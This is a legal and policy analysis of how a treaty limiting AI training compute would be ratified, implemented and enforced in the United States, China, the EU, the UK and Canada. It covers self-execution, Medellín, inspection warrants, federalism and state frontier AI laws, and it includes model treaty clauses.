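A state that is party to an agreement owes its duties to the other parties, but its companies have no duties under it until national law binds them. Suppose the United States ratifies a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company in Oregon then completes a run ten times that size. If Congress has not made such runs unlawful, prosecutors cannot charge the company and no judge can order it to delete the model. The United States has still breached the agreement, and another party such as China could take countermeasures against it.

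The United States could not use the missing statute as a defense. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party may not use its internal law to justify a failure to perform. Article 46 makes an exception if the state consented to the treaty in manifest violation of a fundamental rule of its own law about who can conclude treaties. A legislature's failure to pass a statute does not fall within this exception.

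### Monist and dualist systems

In a *monist* system, a treaty becomes part of national law once the state has ratified and published it. Dutch judges, for example, must set aside a Dutch statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone. In a *dualist* system such as Britain's, a treaty operates only between states, and judges apply it only after parliament has written its contents into a statute. Many countries mix the two. American courts decide treaty by treaty, and sometimes clause by clause, whether a provision is *self-executing*, meaning they can apply it without further legislation.

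The difference between these systems matters less for AI than for a treaty on child custody, for example. Even a Dutch judge could not apply a clause that asks each party to take appropriate measures against dangerous training. In most countries, only the legislature can create a crime or fund an inspectorate. An AI agreement therefore needs legislation almost everywhere, and drafters should worry mainly about what happens if a country never passes it.

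### Four American routes

The United States can make an international commitment in four ways. It makes most of its commitments without the Senate procedure set out in the Constitution, according to *International Law and Agreements*, a report for Congress (Mulligan 2023).

| Route | What it needs | How a later president can undo it | How a later Congress can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate-approved treaty | Two thirds of the senators present, then ratification by the president | By giving notice under the treaty's terms, in modern practice without a vote | By a conflicting statute, which ends the treaty's effect in American courts but not the international duty |
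| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in both houses and the president's signature | Probably by notice, though the statute behind it remains | By repealing that statute |
| Sole executive agreement | A power the president already holds under the Constitution | By notice, without a vote | Usually by a conflicting statute |
| Political commitment | Nothing beyond the president's decision | At any time | By forbidding officials to act on it, or by refusing money |

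None of these routes protects an agreement well against a hostile president. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, senators sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had needed the Senate's consent. Congress has since tried to limit withdrawal from one treaty, with a law of December 2023 that forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty, but nobody has tested in court whether such a law is constitutional.

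For a limit on training, the realistic choice is between the top two rows, a treaty or an agreement approved by Congress. Sole executive agreements suit duties the government can perform by itself. The 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches took effect on signature, and an AI incident channel could do the same. But a 1961 law bars the government from limiting American armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without either a treaty or a further act of Congress, and a ceiling that covered military laboratories could well fall under it. Both routes have been used for arms control. President Nixon used the congressional one in 1972 for his interim agreement with Moscow on long-range missiles.

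A congressional-executive agreement is easier to pass than a treaty. With every senator present, 34 can block a treaty. If the treaty is not self-executing, its supporters must then pass an implementing law, which also has to clear the House and, under present Senate rules, needs 60 senators to end debate. With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress can approve the text and enact the national rules in the same bill. Senators protective of their treaty power would object, and other governments may see the choice of the easier route as a sign of weak support.

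Mulligan explains that a political commitment does not change existing law. Since 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress the text of important non-binding instruments, except those that the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies conclude under their own authority. Legislators cannot read the Shenzhen understanding or put it into law because it is unpublished.

### Medellín and the Avena judgment

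The leading American case on the gap between a treaty duty and a court order is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, was arrested on 29 June 1993 and confessed to taking part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston. The police read him his rights under American law but did not tell him that the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations entitled him to have the Mexican consulate informed of his arrest. A Texas court sentenced him to death. When he later raised this omission, the Texas courts held that he should have done so at trial or on direct appeal.

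Mexico sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Medellín and other prisoners. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction in 1969, when it ratified the consular convention and an optional protocol on disputes. In the Avena judgment of 31 March 2004, the court found that the United States had violated the rights of 51 named Mexicans. The court required the United States to review and reconsider their convictions and sentences, even if state rules barred their claims as too late, but let it choose how to do so.

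On 28 February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum declaring that the United States would comply "by having State courts give effect to the decision". A week later his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, gave notice that the country was leaving the optional protocol. Medellín filed a new application in Texas, relying on both the judgment and the memorandum. The state's highest criminal court dismissed it, holding that neither was binding federal law.

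The Supreme Court agreed by six votes to three on 25 March 2008. Nobody disputed that Avena bound the United States internationally. Chief Justice John Roberts considered whether any treaty had also made it domestic law, and relied mainly on Article 94 of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. He read those words as a promise of later action by governments and legislatures, since the article does not use "shall" or "must". The only remedy under the article is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States can veto enforcement. If judges had to enforce the decisions automatically, the United States would lose the option of refusing to comply, which its veto preserved.

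Bush's memorandum failed for a different reason. A president can make a treaty with the Senate's consent and carry out laws that Congress has passed, but he cannot turn a treaty that is not self-executing into law on his own, because only Congress can make law. The administration also relied on the long practice of settling foreign claims by executive agreement, but the majority considered that power far too narrow to reopen criminal cases in state courts.

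Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented with two colleagues, thought the majority was looking for words that treaty drafters have no reason to write. A treaty has many parties, and each handles domestic effect in its own way, so silence on the subject proves little. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that the Constitution creates no presumption against self-execution, but read "undertakes to comply" as a promise of further steps. Breyer's objection has force for a convention with 170 parties, but much less for an agreement between the United States and China, whose negotiators can write a clause for each country's courts.

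Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008, three weeks after the international court ordered the United States to prevent it. In January 2009 the court found that the United States had committed a further breach. A bill in Congress to give the prisoners a hearing had not passed. *International Law in the American Courts*, a comment in the German Law Journal, also considers how Mexico and other states could lawfully respond to the non-compliance.

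An AI agreement in which each party "undertakes to comply" with the findings of neutral experts would risk the same result. Stevens pointed to stronger wording in the Law of the Sea Convention, which makes decisions of a chamber for seabed disputes enforceable in each party's territory like judgments of its highest court. Drafters could use similar wording only for orders to suspend a training run. They should not rely on it alone, because the Senate can declare, when it consents to a treaty, that the treaty is not self-executing, as it did in 1992 with most of the covenant on civil and political rights. Congress also passed a statute to enforce awards under the 1965 convention on investment disputes, even though that convention already required each state to treat an award's financial obligations like a final judgment of its own courts.

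It is safer to require the statute before the agreement takes effect:

> (1) Before it ratifies this Agreement, each Party shall enact the laws needed to apply it to every person and place within its jurisdiction. (2) Each Party shall deposit those laws with its instrument of ratification, along with a list showing which provision carries out each duty. (3) This Agreement enters into force 30 days after [both Parties] have done so. (4) An order of the experts to suspend a training run shall be enforceable in the courts of each Party as if it were a final judgment of that Party's highest court. (5) If a Party repeals or weakens a listed provision without an adequate replacement, it is in breach from the day the change takes effect.

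Under paragraph 3, a single legislature can keep the agreement out of force for years, as holdout states have done with the nuclear test ban treaty. If negotiators are worried about this delay, they could have the duties that governments perform themselves take effect on signature.

### China

China's 1990 law on concluding treaties sorts international agreements by importance. The State Council, China's central government, negotiates them. The most important go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which legislates between the full congress's annual sessions. The president then ratifies them in line with the committee's decision. Less important agreements need only the State Council's approval, and the least important need only be registered. Under Article 7, a treaty must go to the Standing Committee if it is of a political nature, is inconsistent with Chinese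 law, or needs ratification because its parties have agreed that it does.

A foreign drafter can use the last of these categories by making the agreement subject to ratification in its text. Such an agreement must go to the Standing Committee and then be published in the committee's official bulletin. China would have to use the same procedure to withdraw. On paper, this makes withdrawal harder for China than for the United States, where the president can usually act alone.

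In practice, China's Communist Party decides first. Regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report treaties that affect vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations for Conclusion of International Treaties* says the regulations mainly govern the State Council and its departments. Once the leadership has agreed, the legislature can move quickly. On 28 August 2026, the Standing Committee ratified an extradition treaty with Hungary and adopted a healthcare security law at the same sitting, according to Xinhua's *China passes healthcare security law, appoints civil affairs minister, ratifies extradition treaty* (2026).

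The effect of a ratified treaty in a Chinese court depends on the kind of case. Zhao Jianwen (2010), a Chinese legal scholar, wrote that courts applied some treaties directly and others only through legislation, and argued that treaties should rank above ordinary statutes but below the Constitution. The Supreme People's Court (2023) has since settled the matter for civil and commercial cases with a foreign element. In those cases, a treaty prevails over a conflicting Chinese law, except for clauses on which China made a reservation, and judges must not apply the treaty if doing so would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. A licence for a training run or a fine for an unreported data centre falls outside these cases, so China would need domestic rules to give an AI limit effect.

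Article 30 of *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (NPC Standing Committee, 2023) requires China to perform its treaties in good faith. Article 31 requires it to take measures to implement them, but adds that implementation must not undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests. An official who wanted to keep inspectors out of a laboratory could cite that limit, much as an American president could cite his power to refuse a chemical inspection. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, neither country could use its domestic law to justify breaching a treaty, but the official and the president could still rely on that law at home.

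Article 35 of the same law is more useful to a drafter. Under it, when the UN Security Council adopts binding sanctions, the foreign ministry publishes a notice, and every organisation and individual in China must then comply. Under a similar article, an expert panel's order to suspend a run could bind the Chinese company concerned within a day, without a new statute each time.

China is not close to adopting such an article. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan for the year, includes no revision of the treaty-procedure law. It lists legislation on the healthy development of AI among the projects that officials are still researching and drafting. The State Council could act sooner by regulation, which can create licences and fines but not prison terms. For example, it issued rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before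 China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### The European Union

The European Union can conclude treaties itself, and Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes them binding on its institutions and all its member states. The member governments, meeting in the Council, authorise the talks and later conclude the agreement. The European Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a subject on which it makes law jointly with the Council, as it did for the AI Act.

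The EU acts alone where an agreement would affect common rules it has already made. An agreement on commercial AI models would largely meet that test because of the AI Act, but one on military laboratories would not, because defence is largely a matter for each member state and national security entirely so. A treaty covering both would probably be a *mixed agreement*, which the EU and its member states join together. Mixed agreements can be very slow to enter fully into force. The EU and Canada signed their trade agreement in October 2016 and have applied most of it provisionally since September 2017, but several member states had still not ratified it in 2025. Negotiators could put the military duties in a separate protocol so that one national parliament cannot hold up the commercial limits.

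An agreement concluded by the Union is part of EU law and ranks above regulations such as the AI Act. A person can rely on a provision in court, which lawyers call *direct effect*, if the provision is clear, precise and unconditional and the agreement as a whole allows it. The Court of Justice of the EU has generally refused direct effect to WTO law. In a 1999 case brought by Portugal, it reasoned partly that the Union's main trading partners did not let their own judges enforce those rules, so the Union would be at a disadvantage if European judges did. If American courts treated an AI limit as non-self-executing, European judges might well reason the same way.

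The AI Act would implement only part of a training limit. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can change the threshold on its own, but it cannot turn a duty to notify and manage risks into a ban. The act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. A prohibition like the one in the MIRI draft would need a new EU law, and national laws to cover the armed forces.

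### The United Kingdom

British ministers can sign and ratify a treaty, but they cannot use it to change the law. The Supreme Court restated this rule in 2017, when it held that the government needed an act of Parliament to give notice of leaving the European Union, because leaving would remove rights people held under British law.

Parliament also has a limited say over ratification itself. Under a 2010 act, ministers must normally lay a treaty before both houses for 21 sitting days. If the House of Commons votes against ratification, ministers can state why they still want to ratify and wait another 21 sitting days, but the Commons can vote against it again each time. The act does not require a debate or a vote in favour.

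Governments usually pass any legislation they need before they ratify, which prevents the gap between treaty obligations and domestic law seen in the Medellín case. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act became law in April 1996, and Britain ratified the convention the following month. A British training limit would need a similar act, because a minister who relied on the treaty alone to order a company to stop a training run would lose in court.

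### What an implementing law has to contain

An implementing law for an AI agreement needs at least the following powers, whichever country passes it.

| Power | What the law has to settle | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing or registration | Which clusters and runs need permission, and on what grounds officials may refuse | The government learns of a forbidden run only after it has happened |
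| Reporting | Who must report what, to whom and by when | The state owes notices about events that nobody has to tell it about |
| Inspection | Who may enter, with what notice and with whose approval | A company can lawfully turn international inspectors away |
| Protection of secrets | What inspectors may copy, who may see it, and who pays for a leak | Companies resist, and disclosure laws may expose what they hand over |
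| Penalties | Fines, criminal offences and the power to halt a run | Breaking the limit becomes a cost of business |
| A named authority | Which office receives notices, grants licences and escorts inspectors | Several agencies each assume that another is responsible |

The 1998 American chemical weapons law provides all of these in some form. The president named the State Department as the national authority, and the Commerce Department deals with most of industry. Information companies supply under the convention is exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. A company can sue the US government if the international inspectors leak its trade secrets, which gave industry a reason to accept the inspectors.

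The penalties would need the most change. The law originally set the highest civil fine for refusing an inspection at $25,000, less than the price of one H100 in 2025. The AI Act allows fines on model developers of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Even a fine that large might not deter a developer that expected a forbidden model to be worth far more, so the authority also needs the power to have a cluster switched off while a court considers the case.

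### Consent and warrants

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches, and no treaty can override it. Congress therefore allowed chemical inspectors to enter with either consent or a warrant. Officials first ask the owner or operator for consent, which may be refused for any reason or none.

After a refusal, officials need a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, they ask for an *administrative warrant*, which doesn't require them to suspect anyone. They must show that the convention covers the plant, how it was selected, and what the inspectors will look at. For a challenge inspection, they need a *criminal search warrant*, which requires sworn evidence giving probable cause to believe that a search will uncover a violation. Once a judge has issued the warrant, anyone who wilfully blocks the inspectors breaks the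 law. Congress also barred staff of the environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining the inspections, so that owners need not fear a general search for other offences.

Routine visits to AI data centres could follow this model with little change. The Supreme Court has accepted administrative warrants since 1967, provided that officials choose premises by reasonable standards. An inspectorate that may visit any declared cluster "without giving a reason" would struggle to meet that condition. It should keep a written selection plan, such as a lottery weighted by cluster size. A judge can check such a plan within hours, and the inspectorate need not disclose any suspicion.

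Challenge inspections are harder to reconcile with the Constitution. If China suspected a secret training run in a private building in the United States, American officials would have to apply for a warrant against an American company, using evidence that China might not want to show them. A single unsupported report from a foreign intelligence service might not persuade a judge. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly allows for this problem by letting a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access. The state would still have to address the suspicion by other means, such as electricity records.

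Congress could narrow the gap by requiring operators of large clusters to agree to inspection when they apply for a licence. The Supreme Court has long allowed inspections without a warrant in a few heavily regulated trades, including mining and gun dealing, but in 2015 it refused to add hotels and stressed how few trades qualify. It is uncertain whether large data centres could qualify. A licence condition also would not cover a building whose owner never applied for a licence, which is the kind of site challenge inspections are meant for.

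British law is simpler for the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Act, a minister can authorise an international inspection, and the authorisation itself gives the team a right of entry. American drafters cannot copy that, but they can provide for a judge to be on call at all hours to hear warrant applications.

### Reading a ratification

When a government announces ratification, other states should ask which duties apply on the first day and which must wait for legislation. If the United States ratified an AI agreement under present law, the answers would be roughly as follows.

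| Duty | First day or later | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telling another government about an incident | First day, for anything officials already know | It needs only an instruction from the president |
| Keeping military laboratories within the limit | First day | The armed forces follow orders, though contractors may need new contracts |
| Stopping chip exports to a state in breach | First day, for most sales | Export control law already gives the president this power |
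| Making companies report training runs | Partly later | Existing powers may cover some reports |
| Stopping a company from exceeding the limit | Later | No federal statute forbids the run |
| Letting inspectors into a private data centre | By consent at first | Entry against the owner's will needs a statute and a warrant |
| Enforcing an expert panel's order in court | Later, unless the clause is self-executing | *Medellín* |

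Existing powers are an unreliable stopgap until legislation passes. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Neither decision required a vote in Congress.

The date a law passes can also mislead, because enforcement may begin much later. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect for the United States on 29 April 1997, with a duty to declare relevant industrial plants within 30 days. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, the Commerce Department issued its rules at the end of 1999, and international inspectors entered the first American commercial plant in May 2000. For those three years the United States was a party, but its chemical companies had nothing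 to file. With algorithms improving threefold each year, a training limit delayed that long would be 27 times weaker by the first inspection. Other states should therefore ask a newly ratifying government when its regulations take effect and how to contact the office that enforces them.

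## Binding states, provinces and cities

Even after Congress passes a law to implement an agreement, much of the work of carrying it out falls to state and local governments. American states and cities approve sites for data centres, compete to attract them with tax breaks, and regulate the utilities that power them. The United States could therefore promise to stop large training runs while one of its states was helping to pay for one.

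International law treats a country as a single unit. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds each party for its entire territory unless the treaty or other evidence shows a different intention. Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility makes a country answerable for all its public bodies, including those of "a territorial unit of the State", so a subsidy from Ohio legally counts as a subsidy from the United States.

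This rule doesn't guarantee that governors will comply. In March 1999 the International Court of Justice told the United States to do everything it could to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national on death row in Arizona. It added that Arizona's governor had to act in line with the country's international commitments. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day, and in 2001 the court found the United States in breach.

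Some federal governments ask for relief from the rule because they lack the power to overrule their provinces. Others have the power but are reluctant to use it for political reasons. Kierstead (1993), in *An International Bind*, puts Canada in the first group and the United States and Australia in the second. She cites an earlier study of American delegates who claimed constitutional incapacity in negotiations on the International Labour Organization. Its author suspected that they had relied on a doctrine of states' rights that had practically no force by 1900. Other governments can rarely check such a claim, so a drafter should ask for the legal basis in writing.

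### Three clauses compared

A treaty can impose *full responsibility*, either expressly or by saying nothing about federal states. It can instead require only an effort from central governments, as Article XXIV:12 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) does with the words "such reasonable measures as may be available". A *federal clause* usually goes further by limiting a federal country's duties to what its central government has power to do. For everything else, the government only has to recommend action to its states or provinces. The International Law Commission regards such a clause as an exception to the general rule, valid only between the parties and for the subjects the treaty covers.

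Suppose Ohio gives free land and a tax exemption to a company whose data centre then completes a training run of 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft.

| Clause | Is the United States in breach over the run? | Is it in breach over Ohio's subsidy? |
|---|---|---|
| Full responsibility | Yes | Yes, if the treaty forbids support for such runs |
| "Reasonable measures" | Yes, unless it used the powers it had | Yes, unless it made a real effort to stop Ohio |
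| Duties limited to central powers | Yes, because Congress can regulate the company | Arguable; it may only have to recommend that Ohio stop |

The effort clause gives the United States less protection than its wording suggests. In 1992 a GATT panel refused to let the United States rely on Article XXIV:12 to defend state laws that favoured local brewers and winemakers, because federal law could override them. Kierstead concludes that such rulings left the clause almost meaningless.

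The clause leaves some room to consider local hardship. Under an official note to GATT, reproduced by Law Insider, "reasonable measures" need not include repealing a national law that authorises local taxes, if the taxes violate only the letter of the rules and repeal would cause serious local hardship. A similar allowance in an AI agreement would encourage a state such as Ohio to seek an exemption for a data centre by arguing that many local jobs depend on it.

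When governments set up the WTO, they added an understanding that makes each member "fully responsible" for its regional and local governments' compliance, while keeping the duty to take reasonable measures to ensure it. If a member can't make a province comply, the injured member can seek compensation or retaliate, but neither remedy would undo a training run that an AI agreement prohibits.

Kierstead also describes a *territorial clause*, which lets a federal country choose which of its provinces a treaty applies to. The clause works for conventions that make commercial law more uniform, but not for treaties where each party's duties depend on the others performing theirs. If a treaty limiting AI training had such a clause, companies could avoid the limit by building in a province the treaty didn't cover.

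### Treaties and the powers of American states

The United States has little constitutional need for a federal clause, because the Supreme Court held in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) that Congress can pass the laws needed to carry out a valid treaty, even on subjects it could not otherwise regulate. The case concerned migratory birds. Congress passed a law to protect them in 1913, but two federal courts held that the subject belonged to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued Ray Holland, the federal game warden who enforced the new law, and the Supreme Court ruled against the state by seven votes to two.

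An AI agreement would rarely depend on *Holland*. The Court has since read Congress's power over interstate commerce much more broadly, and that power almost certainly covers a company that buys chips from other states and sells its model nationwide. The ruling might matter for a hobbyist or a small college that trained a model on 20 chips and sold nothing.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows the risk that such small cases pose. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. She tried at least 24 times to poison the friend by spreading chemicals on her car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered one minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law forbids anyone to use a toxic chemical except for peaceful purposes.

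All nine justices agreed that the conviction could not stand, but for different reasons. Six held that Congress had not made clear that it meant to turn a local assault, which Pennsylvania could prosecute itself, into a federal chemical weapons offence. They therefore did not have to reconsider *Holland*. The other three thought the law plainly covered Bond and was unconstitutional as applied to her, and two of them rejected *Holland*'s reasoning outright.

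A well-paid professional could afford, from personal savings, enough chips to exceed the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. If Congress implemented the draft with a general ban on "dangerous AI development", a judge might follow *Bond* and read the ban as not covering a cluster in a private home, leaving it to state law. Congress can avoid this by writing numerical thresholds for chips and operations into the statute and stating that it applies to local and non-commercial projects.

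The Court has held in several cases since 1992 that Congress may not order states to pass laws or run federal programmes. In 1997, for example, it freed county sheriffs from a duty to check the backgrounds of gun buyers. *Holland* also leaves open whether Congress may give states such orders to carry out a treaty, and the justices have not settled the question since. A duty on state utility commissions to refuse electricity to unlicensed clusters would therefore be open to challenge, whereas a federal ban on power companies supplying them would be much safer legally.

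### State laws that cut across foreign policy

A state law can also fail because it interferes with foreign policy that the federal government has already set. In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law that penalised companies bidding for state contracts if they did business in Burma. Three months later Congress adopted its own sanctions, which the president could tighten or lift as Burma's conduct changed. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law. A president who offers to lift sanctions has less to bargain with if Massachusetts keeps its own. The same problem would arise if an AI agreement let the president restore a country's access to American chips in stages while a state continued to boycott that country's suppliers.

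*Crosby* rested on an act of Congress, but in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) the Court ruled against a California law because it conflicted with the policy behind executive agreements. The law required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs. President Clinton had made agreements with Germany, Austria and France that favoured voluntary settlement through an international commission. The vote was five to four. None of the agreements expressly barred state disclosure laws, and the dissenters objected that none dealt with disclosure at all.

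The scope of *Garamendi* remains unclear. In *Medellín* the Court tied it closely to the long practice of settling foreign claims by executive agreement. A president who signed an executive agreement with China on AI incidents could argue that it overrides a conflicting state law, but the argument would require courts to extend *Garamendi* to a subject with no comparable history.

A political commitment is even weaker grounds for displacing state law. Suppose the president promises Beijing that both governments will keep incident reports secret, and a New York official publishes one. The Supreme Court did not rely on a non-binding promise to displace state law in either *Crosby* or *Garamendi*. A company could cite *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), which struck down the way Oregon applied an inheritance law because state judges were using it to judge communist governments. The Court has hardly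 relied on that case since.

### Canada's provinces

In Canada, the central government can sign a treaty that it cannot carry out. Ottawa ratified several international labour conventions and passed laws on working hours and minimum wages to implement them. In 1937 the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court, struck the laws down because those subjects belonged to the provinces. Kierstead wrote in 1993 that the ruling was still law, and the Supreme Court of Canada has not overturned it.

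Canada's federal government could probably ban a dangerous training run under its criminal law power, which has supported federal limits on toxic substances. In 2021 the Supreme Court also upheld a national minimum carbon price, reasoning that one province's failure to act would harm the others. But the provinces run most of the electricity system and the universities, so the federal government may need provincial laws to regulate power supply or university computing centres. Canada could offer a firm ceiling on training while asking for flexibility in those two areas. It could also get the provinces' agreement before ratifying, which would take longer but give the other parties a commitment they could rely on.

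### Agreements the centre will not make

The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI, so some advocates may turn to state governments instead. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and its Compact Clause requires Congress to consent to any "Agreement or Compact" a state makes with another state or a foreign power. Since 1893, however, the Supreme Court has applied this requirement only to agreements that could increase the states' power at the expense of federal supremacy. Its leading cases concern agreements between states, so the rule for foreign agreements is less certain.

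Other federations give their members more power to make international agreements. The Swiss constitution, for example, lets cantons conclude some agreements with foreign governments. *Constitutional Subdivisions of States or Unions and their Capacity to conclude Treaties* (Steinberger, 1967) discusses a draft article that would have recognised this capacity wherever a federal constitution allowed it. Governments removed the article before adopting the Vienna Convention, and Canada was among those that opposed including it.

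California's carbon market is the best test of what an American state can do. California and Quebec each require large polluters to hold permits for their emissions. Under a 2013 agreement, companies in either place can use permits issued in the other, and the two governments hold joint auctions. The Trump administration sued California in October 2019, arguing that the state was conducting its own foreign policy.

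Federal district judge William Shubb rejected the claims in two 2020 rulings. In March he held that the agreement was neither a forbidden treaty nor a compact that needed consent. Each government had adopted its own rules, and California remained free to change its rules or leave the agreement. In July he rejected an argument based on *Garamendi* because the administration had not shown a real conflict with a definite foreign policy. The government appealed, but the case ended in 2021 after President Biden took office. No higher court has ruled on the question, and the judgment does not bind other judges.

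Members are free to leave, which helped the agreement in court but also makes it fragile. Ontario joined the market in January 2018, elected a new government in June and cancelled its programme in July, although members had agreed to try to give 12 months' notice.

Sharing incident reports or test results suits subnational cooperation better than limiting AI training does, because each report is useful even if some governments stay out. A ceiling on training in California would achieve little if companies could do the same run in Texas, whereas a carbon market can lose a member and still reduce emissions. States can share this information through non-binding memoranda, such as the one on climate that California signed with China's main planning agency in 2013. They would need to check their own laws first. California's frontier AI law lists the governor, the legislature, the federal government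 and other state agencies as possible recipients of incident reports, but no foreign regulator.

### The frontier AI laws of three states

California, New York and Illinois have the laws that such cooperation would build on.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From the start of 2027 |
| Main duties | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Published safety frameworks, reports on models, incident reports, registration | Similar to California's |
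| Outside audit | No | No | Yes |

New York's fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. At 2025 prices, $3 million would buy fewer than 100 H100s. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the state set up a unit on 17 November to enforce the law. Crowell & Moring thinks the three statutes together have created a "de facto national standard" for reporting by frontier developers.

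A company cannot escape New York's law just by leaving the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the law covers models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in New York, so a developer in Texas would have to give up its New York business to avoid it. The Supreme Court accepted comparable reach in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs affected.

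None of the three laws limits the amount of computation used in training. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this restraint, arguing that required transparency is the right start for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. New York's law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit. Ohio's subsidised run of 10²⁵ operations would exceed the MIRI limit tenfold, but New York's law would not cover the resulting model.

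### Federal attempts to override them

The federal government has tried for more than a year to displace state AI laws, but Congress has not yet passed a statute that does so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict.

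The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). It is right on the main point. An executive order can direct federal officials to sue or withhold money where Congress has let them, but it doesn't repeal a state law. An agency can override state law only within the powers Congress has given it.

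Pressure has done more than legal argument to hold back state AI laws. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Even so, more of the other states were regulating AI by June, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026).

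A new task force may continue the lawsuits. In October the Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over the earlier task force's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force's main stated purpose is to act against criminals and foreign states that misuse AI.

Congress could settle the matter by preempting state law. A House draft in June would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects on which states could most usefully cooperate with foreign governments.

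The bill changed direction after the Democrats won both chambers. One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed in November that federal law set a floor, overriding only state laws that protect the public less. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). As of early December, Trahan had not released the full text.

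The two sides still disagree over whether a floor would be enough. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. A floor would not achieve this, because New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Fiefia would let states handle matters like fraud and children's safety and leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. His division suits an international agreement, which would mostly concern those catastrophic risks.

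A floor is compatible with a treaty in most respects. A country does not breach a limit of 10²⁴ operations because one of its states sets a lower one. A conflict would arise if a state's openness law exposed confidential notices, or if its officials kept inspectors out. The following clause would leave states free to be stricter, but not in those ways:

> (1) This Agreement applies throughout each Party's territory. A Party is responsible for the acts of its states, provinces and local authorities as for its own. (2) No Party, state, province or local authority shall provide money, land, electricity or tax relief for a training run that exceeds the limit. (3) Where only a state or province can enact a law that this Agreement requires, the Party shall deposit that law when it ratifies. (4) If a state, province or local authority prevents compliance, the Party shall inform the other Parties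 within seven days and use every lawful power to end the obstruction. The Party remains responsible until the obstruction ends. (5) States and provinces may set stricter limits and shorter deadlines, but shall not obstruct inspectors or publish information that this Agreement protects.

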